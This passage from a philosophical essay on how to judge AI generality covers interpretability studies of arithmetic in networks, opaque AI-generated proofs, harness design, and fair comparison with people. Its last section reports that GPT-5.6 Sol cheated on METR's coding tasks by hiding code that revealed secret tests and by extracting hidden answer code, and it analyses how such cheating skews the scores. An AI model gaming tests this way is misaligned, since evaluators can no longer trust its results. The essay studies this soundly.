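*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanisms of thought. The paper adds that Centaur could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that don't come from humans. This is a serious fault in a theory of the human mind, but not clearly one in a general agent, since the ability to learn any kind of regularity is part of what people mean by generality.

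Making a model's process look more human doesn't necessarily help it with new tasks. In one experiment that Richardson and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model directly on measures of how people go about a task. The model became more like people on the tasks used in training but improved little on others.

### Arithmetic inside networks

Researchers have examined routes in more detail in arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out the method the networks had learned.

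The networks turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations using formulas from trigonometry. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full circle plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Schools don't teach children to add this way, but the method works for every pair of numbers.

At first, the networks memorised the sums in their training data and got other sums wrong. Much later, they suddenly began to answer the others correctly, a change that researchers call "grokking". Inside the networks, the change was gradual. The parts that performed the rotations grew stronger while the networks still relied on memorised answers, which later disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that these parts appeared before the sudden improvement on new sums.

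This is good evidence for the evidential claim. Suppose we save one copy of a network soon after it memorises the training sums and another just before the sudden improvement. Both copies get the training sums right and most new sums wrong, so their scores hardly differ. But we could tell which one was close to a general method by looking inside the networks. However, Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for only because they had already worked out the finished method.

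*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that several large language models relied mostly on a small set of neurons to do arithmetic. Each neuron followed a simple partial rule. For 38 + 25, for example, one neuron might make answers between 60 and 70 more likely, and another might do the same for answers ending in 3. Together they make 63 the most likely answer. When the researchers disabled a few of the rules associated with a problem, accuracy fell sharply. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

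A set of partial rules should fail on sums the rules don't cover, while the rotation method should work on every sum of the kind it handles. The rotation method is more general but less familiar, since people often check a sum by its rough size and last digit.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that networks can learn quite different mechanisms for modular addition when the training settings change, and proposes that these mechanisms all implement one abstract algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that language models add using a method like Nanda's. On multiplication, Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found that language models begin with shortcuts that use few of the input symbols and gradually learn more complicated ones, but do not learn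 the general algorithm. The last digit of a product, for instance, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while a middle digit depends on many more.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined small networks that had learned to multiply on a clock with a prime number of hours. These networks turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. On a 7-hour clock, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Since 2 is the second power of 3 and 6 is the third, a network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding two and three to get the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 on that clock.

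The route a neural network takes to a result depends on the task and the training, so these studies do not support a general statement about how neural networks calculate. Researchers have to determine the route for each system before they can use it to predict anything.

### Looking inside before the test

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the evidential claim more directly. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on five tasks for which researchers at least partly understood the model's internal mechanisms. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two others, for example, whether $7 is between $5 and $10. It works out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and researchers can locate both intermediate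 results inside the network.

The team then changed details that should make no difference. For example, when they replaced the dollar sign with the lira sign, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. They wanted to predict which of its answers were correct.

Their best method copies an intermediate result from the new question into the model while it works on old questions that it answers correctly. If the copied result changes those answers as it should, the method predicts that the answer to the new question is also correct. The usual alternative is to rely on the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer.

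The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. For prices in lira, the internal method scored 0.86 and confidence scored 0.63. The internal method scored 0.997 and confidence scored 0.77 on a task about which of two people receives something, with names from another language. The internal method did best in eight of the ten changed conditions.

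The internal method did worse than confidence in one of the other two conditions, scoring 0.86 against 0.93. It also did slightly worse on ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did worse on MMLU because the questions have little in common apart from their format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them.

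The experiment is strong evidence that knowing the route can help predict performance when conditions change. But the changes were small, and the tasks stayed the same. A general agent is interesting because of what it can do on new kinds of tasks, and nobody yet has a mechanism to check for those.

### Success by unknown routes

Nobody knows in similar detail how leading AI models solve difficult mathematics, yet they have become much better at it. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved.

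The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first version of Tier 4 had 50 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43. The update corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors may have lowered the early score, but not by enough to explain the difference. Even if 42% of the original 50 problems had been impossible to get right, 29 would remain. A score of 5% means two or three correct answers, which is at most about 10% of the 29.

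These results are a reason for caution about drawing pessimistic conclusions from what researchers find inside a model. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues suggested that better mathematics might require fundamental changes to how language models are trained and built. Training has since changed, so they may have been partly right. But a model that relies on partial rules for each small step can still follow a sound method overall if it writes its steps down and checks them, so someone who examined only the small steps would underestimate it.

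Astra's success shows that people can have strong evidence of ability without knowing the route. It doesn't show that the route is irrelevant, and the unknown route may be a very good one. The strength of the evidence depends partly on how closely the problems resemble the ones in Astra's training.

Astra settled five Erdős conjectures that nobody had published an answer to, so it can't have seen those answers beforehand. It might have seen the answers to a fixed set of problems, which could inflate its score on them.

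Astra more likely had practised on many similar problems and learned methods that it could reuse. Mathematicians learn in the same way, so its ability would still be real, but we could infer less about how it would do on problems that need unfamiliar methods. Astra settled nearly all of Tier 4 but only two of the 68 Erdős conjectures within budget. Its training may have covered problems like those in Tier 4 much better than open research. The conjectures may also be harder, since mathematicians had already tried and failed to settle them. We cannot tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right.

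One way to measure the effect of practice is to change a detail that practice would have made familiar but that doesn't matter to the problem. Beger and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. In the public puzzles of the first two ARC-AGI tests, they replaced the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "@". They ran each test twice.

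| Test | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

They concluded that the model had become too dependent on the usual digits. The symbols may also have been harder to read for reasons unrelated to practice. Even if practice explains the whole drop, the model kept more than four-fifths of its score on the first test, and between 57% and 75% on the second. Familiarity with the format accounts for part of the model's success, but probably not most of it. A similar experiment on FrontierMath would have to change more than the notation, for example by requiring a combination of methods that no published problem uses.

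### An experiment that would separate the views

A better experiment would start with two systems that do equally well on every existing test but work differently inside. The two orbit networks are good candidates. The ellipse-fitting network is more accurate, so the experimenters would first have to make the two equally accurate, perhaps by stopping its training early, and then check that each still used its own method.

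Next, the experimenters would ask two groups of people to predict how the networks will do on new tasks. One group would see only the test scores, and the other would also see what researchers had found inside the networks. The new tasks could involve a comet that passes the sun only once, on a path that is not an ellipse, or a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway through its orbit. Soon after the engine fires, the spacecraft's last two positions would reflect only the new orbit, but a network that uses the last hundred would still mix the old orbit with the new one.

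If the group with inside information made better predictions, and the same happened with many other pairs of systems, the evidential claim would have much stronger support. If the two groups did equally well, looking inside would not have improved the predictions, at least with current methods.

The experimenters could also let each network learn from examples of the new tasks and count how many it needed. How to interpret the results would then depend on which of the four views of generality one holds.

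| Result | Success view | Reachability view | Efficiency view | Process view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one network can ever learn the new tasks | That network is more general | That network is more general | That network is more general | Depends on how each works |
| Both learn them, but one needs far fewer examples | The quick learner is more general if slow learning costs it results | Equal | The quick learner is more general | Depends on how each works |
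| Both do equally well on every task, with equally few examples | Equal | Equal | Equal | One may still be more intelligent |

In the last case, further testing could not settle the disagreement, because the two networks would differ in intelligence only if the constitutive claim were true. The experiment could still show how often such cases occur. If systems that reach results by different routes nearly always perform differently on some new task, the constitutive claim matters mainly for imaginary machines such as Block's. If many pairs perform equally well however widely people test them, the choice between the success view and the process view will affect how people judge real systems.

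## Routes that people cannot follow

Researchers can explain how the two orbit networks work because each is small and does one job, but nobody can give a similar explanation of the AI systems that now prove new theorems. Whether this counts against those systems' generality depends partly on what it means for a route to be opaque.

In his work on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that bears on whether to believe its result. The same long multiplication can therefore be opaque to a four-year-old and clear to an adult. A process is essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to ever know all those elements.

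People may be unable to follow a process because it has too many steps or because nobody knows what the steps accomplish. Programmers wrote every formula in a weather simulation, but no one could work through the trillions of calculations behind a single forecast. Someone could list every multiplication in a neural network, but they would need to do a lot more research to learn that the network was adding numbers by rotating them, as Nanda's networks did.

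### What people can still check

People can check some results without knowing how the agent found them. Someone who uses universal search to factor a large number may not know why the successful program worked, but can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors.

Other results can only be tested over time. No short calculation shows that a strange chess move is good, but people can play many games with it and count the wins. This gives weaker support than checking a result by multiplication. If a system correctly predicted whether tumours would grow in 95 of 100 patients, there is some reason to trust its predictions for similar patients, but much less for patients unlike those it was tested on.

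Some results are impossible to check. Suppose a government accepts a treaty because an AI system predicts that refusing would lead to war. No one will see what would have happened if the government had refused. People can judge the advice only by the reasons for it or by the system's record on other questions, so they have very little evidence if they cannot follow the system's reasoning.

The available tools also affect what people can check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Once someone has translated a proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a computer can do most of the checking.

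These differences affect how much people should trust an agent. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Mike Winer, a physicist who left the Institute for Advanced Study to work on AI safety. He says that an explanation of a model's good performance would show whether it does well "for the right reasons". Without such an explanation, people have less evidence about an agent's ability, but that does not make the agent less able.

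### General cleverness

In December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he doubted genuine artificial general intelligence was within reach of current tools. He thought a weaker but still valuable "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. He defined general cleverness as the ability to solve many kinds of complex problem by "somewhat ad hoc means". These means may rely on chance or brute-force computation, and they may be ungrounded or fallible. They may also be either uninterpretable or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. He concluded that they would not qualify as the result of true intelligence.

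The use of chance is a poor reason for that conclusion. A person who is stuck on a problem may try ideas at random, and some of the best methods for testing whether a large number is prime use random choices. Fallibility is also a poor reason, because all mathematicians make mistakes and would be excluded too.

Brute force is a better reason than opacity for calling a method unintelligent. Universal search reaches a vast range of results by brute force, and it seems unintelligent even though people can follow it perfectly well. The efficiency view explains this more directly, since the search wastes enormous amounts of time and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

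In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture he gave that July, Tao calls generative AI ungrounded, meaning that it optimises for output that looks satisfactory rather than for the quality the output is supposed to have. Such a system may write a proof that looks right but is wrong. This is a serious fault, but the success view already counts it, because it produces bad results wherever appearance and truth differ. A strict checker also removes much of the problem. If Lean rejects every incorrect proof, a system gains nothing by submitting one that only looks correct.

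Opacity adds little to Tao's argument, because he presents it as one of two alternatives. He gives a system no credit if people can't interpret its means, and none if they can and find a familiar trick. In the first case, the worry seems to be that people would find a trick if they could look. Tao compares the tools to a magic show, where awe can fade once the audience learns how the magician did it. In that comparison, not knowing the route makes the performance seem more impressive.

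His conclusion depends mainly on the words "ad hoc". If a system has an enormous stock of unconnected tricks, it is reasonable to say it lacks something a good mathematician has. That claim is about the system's inner workings, so it belongs to the process view. Opacity makes the claim harder to support, because someone who can't follow a route can't be sure it is ad hoc.

Tao's later statements are mainly about the purpose of mathematics. In his 2026 essay, he assumes for the sake of argument that AI tools will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics, then asks what mathematicians want from their subject. In September 2026, he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of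 understanding. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Tao, in a lecture on 9 October, called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone harmful to mathematics. These points could all be true even if the machines were as intelligent as any mathematician.

### Opacity in people and in AlphaZero

People can't follow most of their own thinking either. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao praises a mathematical "sense of smell", an intuition for when something in an argument is wrong, and says that generative AI lacks it. But he credits AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, with a similar sense for good and bad positions, even though it can't produce an explanation of why a position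 is good.

Patel makes a related point about science in *Terence Tao*, his introduction to an interview with the mathematician. Copernicus's theory, with its circular orbits around the sun, made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred theory. Patel thinks the better theory, Copernicus's, survived through a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to put into words. If being unable to explain how a result was reached counted against intelligence, it would count against some of the best scientific judgement in history.

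People can often give reasons for an answer afterwards, but those reasons may have little to do with how they reached it. A mathematician who wakes up with the idea for a proof can write out the proof perfectly without knowing where the idea came from.

Counting opacity against an agent has a more basic problem, which is that opacity depends on the observer. The same agent would be more general relative to an expert than to a beginner. It would become more general when someone published a good explanation of how it works, and less general if it advanced so far that people could no longer follow it. None of the four main views has these consequences. Even the process view is about what happens inside an agent, whether or not anyone knows about it. Ned Block thought his lookup table had no intelligence at all, though it is among the easiest machines to follow.

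A route can become clearer to people even if the agent stays the same, as happened with AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from the program, described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They gave four top grandmasters positions typical of these concepts, and all four got better at solving them. They concluded that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people don't yet have but can grasp. In Humphreys's terms, this part of its play was opaque to the grandmasters but not essentially opaque.

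Only four players took part, and practice alone may explain some of their improvement. Learning one of the concepts also doesn't let a player follow everything AlphaZero does when it chooses a move. But the argument holds even if the grandmasters learned only a little. If AlphaZero were less intelligent because people couldn't follow it, it would have become more intelligent when the grandmasters learned its concepts, even though it played chess no better than before.

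### Explaining as a goal of its own

Opacity can matter to generality in a more limited way. Helping others understand a result is a goal, just as winning a game is, so an agent that can't do it lacks one ability. David Deutsch, who defines people by their power to explain, would consider this a grave defect if it meant that the agent had no explanation at all. On the success view, the agent loses only the reward it would have earned in environments where others need to understand its results.

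To have this ability, an agent needs to explain its result, which is different from explaining how it found the result. The mathematician who woke up with an idea can explain the idea but not how it arose. Similarly, an AI system might search in a way that nobody can follow, then present a proof that students enjoy reading. A complete record of its search might run to millions of pages without helping anyone understand the result.

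Cohn (2026) doubts that anyone can separate answers from understanding so neatly. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, he argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask someone else for the answers. If he is right, an agent that only gives answers will often be less useful than it seems, because its users will ask the wrong questions. This is a strong reason to want explanations, but it applies less to an agent that can choose good questions for itself.

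*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* also quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who says that if mathematics is valuable for discovering what is true, whether or not people understand it, then mathematicians should welcome the truths that AI finds. Cohn would reject that premise, since he thinks understanding is the main point of academic mathematics. Neither position implies that the system that found the truths is less intelligent.

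### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about proofs they couldn't follow long before language models existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. They considered the smallest map that would need five colours, if one existed, and showed that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions. A computer then checked each arrangement and found that a map containing it could not be the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

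The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had gone through the whole proof, and that none could. He accepted the theorem, but he thought a traditional proof has to be something a person can survey from beginning to end. In his view, mathematicians knew this theorem partly through an experiment done by computer, so they had to change what they meant by "proof" to count it as proved.

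Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary mathematical genius on Mars. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, then begins to announce results without proofs, saying only that he has verified them. The other Martians trust him and come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Their mathematics has changed, but nothing in the story suggests that Simon has become a worse mathematician. Tymoczko's objection is about what the others know when they rely on him.

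The computer's work in the four-colour proof was hard to follow only because there was so much of it. Anyone who understood the method could check a single arrangement by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished verifying a version of the entire proof with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. This largely removed the worry about programming errors but did not shorten the list of cases. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that proofs of this type, which examine a myriad of cases, may establish a fact without giving much insight into why it holds.

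Human referees also cannot always verify a proof. According to The Indian Express, Thomas Hales's proof of the best way to pack spheres combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

### Proofs that hardly anyone understands

In August 2026, Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. He proposed that mathematicians regard such a proof as incomplete. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a strong candidate for such a proof. One of the company's internal systems had produced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time.

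NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI also published a Lean version, which compiled as expected, and few mathematicians believed the proof was wrong. But several who looked at the 166-page paper found it virtually unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it did not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

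The successful Lean check is good evidence that each step follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the theorem is the one people had in mind. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that a proof assistant will accept a flawless proof of "a subtly different theorem". For example, someone might want to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, the statement would be trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept the proof. So a person still has to read the definitions, even if nobody reads the proof.

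On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI provided summaries of its reasoning for 10 of the groups. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A computer can check these, but readers have to work through the others themselves.

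OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The company revised 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs.

Independent checking was still at an early stage that month. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the corrections to an internal audit, and that about half the results were published without full verification. News reports differ on whether the mathematicians who advise the company confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says they did, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI consulted them about the release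 but they have not endorsed the findings.

Many mathematicians judged the work by its results anyway. One manuscript claims a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal.

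The release also bears on whether the model relies on brute force. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is modest compared with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. But Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget, says people should treat claims about single agents as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. This opacity comes from OpenAI's decision not to release the model, so it is not evidence about how the model thinks.

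The badly written papers are evidence that the model explains poorly, though it may do better when someone asks for an explanation instead of a proof. Tao finds that AI systems often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. Their writing can also be too polished, without the apologetic remarks or unusually careful lemmas that help readers of human proofs see where the difficulty lies.

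Some AI-written proofs do meet a high standard. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which experts graded solutions to ten research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that the experts considered essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

An expert can approve a well-written proof without learning much from it, so a better test of explanation would measure what readers can do afterwards. Mathematicians could study a model's account of a proof and then try to use its main idea on a different problem. The AlphaZero study measured something similar in chess and found that the grandmasters improved after studying the concepts. However, AlphaZero can only play, so Schut and colleagues had to explain the concepts themselves.

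## Which means count as the agent's own

AlphaZero needed researchers to explain its concepts, so whether "the system" can teach chess depends on whether we count those researchers as part of it. Even someone who cares only about results has to decide this, because a result has to be attributed to some agent. They also have to decide whether a result counts if the agent broke the rules to get it.

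### The notebook and the pencil

A person with a notebook can remember more than the same person without one. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that an outside aid can sometimes be part of a person's mind.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen with a button, including the time to choose the button. They often press it just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a future player had a brain implant that rotated shapes equally fast, we would count its work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

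Clark and Chalmers's main example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

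Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to every book a person might consult. Otto uses his notebook constantly, can easily get at its contents and trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that a belief requires this. They think the internet would usually fail to meet these conditions.

The main objection is that relying on something does not make it part of the mind. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, nerves make muscles contract without being part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa ask what kind of process goes on inside the notebook or the pencil, and propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't come from social convention. They admit that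 psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

The objection defeats any argument that a thing is part of the mind just because the agent relies on it, but Clark and Chalmers argue from the specific job that the notebook does. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy, and they add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its activity means. The remaining disagreement is over whether a thing belongs to the mind because of the job it does or because of how it works inside. This is much like the disagreement between the success view and the process view.

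### Drawing the line for a score

A measure of generality needs a boundary between the agent and its environment, but it doesn't need a theory of the mind. Legg and Hutter divide everything into these two parts, so Otto's notebook must belong to one or the other. If it belongs to the environment, a fair comparison gives Inga the same notebook, just as it gives the heir and the genius the same fortune. If it belongs to the agent, it counts like knowledge or memory, and Otto takes it into every environment. Otto reaches the museum either way, but the choice determines whether the score describes him alone or him with his notebook.

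It also matters who filled the notebook. A blank one gives Otto more memory, but he still has to find things out and decide what to record. If a friend has written down the solution to every problem he will face, the notebook contains the friend's work. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether Otto's past acceptance of the entries mattered to belief, but where the entries came from matters a great deal to a test of learning.

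AI systems raise the same question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus its harness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes four parts: the model, the harness, the environment and the user who grants authority. Legg and Hutter's scheme has only two parts, the agent and the environment, and we could count the harness as part of either.

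Most tasks require some kind of harness. A language model takes in text and produces text, and nothing carries over to the next request unless software supplies it again. A model therefore needs at least a minimal harness to play a game, and the designers of that harness decide how much information carries over between requests.

OpenAI found that this decision accounted for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. After OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

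OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound. Human players could remember their plans between moves during the test, and preserved reasoning lets Sol do the same. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to give every company's model the same minimal interface. Astra's scores of 62.7% with that harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's are therefore both legitimate, but they measure different combinations of model and memory. Memory mattered even more than the amount of reasoning. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW.

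*Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies Clark and Chalmers's idea to such systems and proposes speed as the test. A memory store that answers in about 100 microseconds is fast compared with a step of reasoning, so it can count as the agent's own working memory if the agent's software routinely consults it. A store on a network takes about 100 milliseconds and counts as an outside service. Clark and Chalmers would probably not draw the line there. They describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and say that she still believes what she can retrieve without a struggle. By that standard, slowness rules out a store only when the delay stops the agent from using it.

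### A fair comparison with people

The participants who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad and could not run code. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results in a separate trial, where it could write programs, as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Testers could compare Astra with people more fairly by taking away its tools, to see what each can do unaided. Alternatively, they could give people the same tools and enough time to use them, to see what each can do with ordinary equipment.

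In either case, the testers should hold several things fixed:

- what the players know about the rules and the scoring
- whether they can keep their plans and notes between moves
- which tools they can use, and how much time and how many attempts they get
- whether anyone helps them during the task or prepared material for it beforehand

Holding these fixed can mean giving the two sides different equipment. Programmers use editors designed for human eyes and hands. Zhu and Cai describe SWE-agent, a system that gives a language model its own commands for finding, editing and testing code. They conclude that when a redesigned interface changes what the model can do, its benchmark score isn't due to the model alone. But people would also do worse with an interface designed for a machine, so a fair test lets each side use one that suits it.

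Prepared material is a more serious problem. The Duke University harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 on one game but not on another, and it may have contained some of its developers' insight into the first kind of game. A general-purpose memory is closer to Otto's blank notebook.

A scientist who leads a team can reach results that she couldn't reach alone, but the team is not usually part of her mind. According to Adams and Aizawa, one of Clark's conditions for counting a resource as part of someone's mind is that the person accepts the information it provides more or less automatically, and good researchers check each other's work. We can still treat the whole team as an agent, in which case the 10,000 AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations should be compared with a large research institute rather than with one mathematician. If the scientist found and directed her colleagues herself,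 that skill counts as her own. To test it, we would give every candidate the same pool of possible colleagues.

### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours, however long the model itself takes.

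Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

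| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The upper end of the interval for the 71-hour estimate is more than five years of full-time work, and the 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

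To see how a change in scoring can have such a large effect, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths and cheats mostly on the longest tasks.

| Time people need | Solved fairly | Cheated | Failed | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
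| 16 hours | 3 | 6 | 1 | 30% | 75% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% to 30% as tasks lengthen from 4 to 16 hours, so the 50% point is at about 8 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate doesn't fall towards 50% within that range, and the testers have to guess how far beyond 16 hours the 50% point lies. If they discard the attempts that involved cheating, only four attempts at the longest tasks remain. In Sol's case, discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

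None of the three treatments shows how well Sol could have done without cheating. A model that copies an answer might have been able to solve the task, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming skill when it has shown skill at finding loopholes. Discarding the attempt would not bias the score if the model cheated at random, but a model that cheats mainly when stuck would lose its worst attempts and look better than it is.

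### Rules as part of the goal

Someone who defines intelligence by success doesn't have to give Sol full credit for a result it got by cheating, because in Legg and Hutter's framework the reward at each step can depend on everything the agent has done so far. One of their environments, for example, rewards the agent only for changing its action.

Take any environment that pays for winning. We can describe a second environment that works in the same way but follows a different rule for the reward in round k:

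- The reward is rₖ, as before, if none of the actions a₁ to aₖ₋₁ was forbidden.
- The reward is 0 if any of them was.

If a program can tell from the history whether an action was forbidden, the second environment is computable. Its total reward is no higher than before, so it still meets Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 and is already one of the environments that Υ sums over. Winning without cheating is therefore another goal, and following the rules is part of achieving it.

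Three students each take an open-book exam and a closed-book exam with the same questions. Copying from the book always gives the right answer, and working without it succeeds 60% of the time. The first student always copies, and scores 1 in the open-book exam and 0 in the closed-book exam. The second never opens the book, and scores 0.6 in both. The third reads the rules and copies only when they allow it, and scores 1 and 0.6. If the exams count equally, the students' averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The success view therefore ranks the third student highest without a separate principle about honesty.

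METR's lowest and highest estimates similarly concern two different goals, finishing the task within the rules and getting the test to accept the answer by any means, so they can differ just as a student's marks in the two exams can. The highest estimate is also an imperfect measure of the second goal, because a model that knew it was free to cheat might do so more often. METR also believes that the wording of its instructions affects how much a model cheats, and an unclear instruction leaves the model unsure which goal it has been given.

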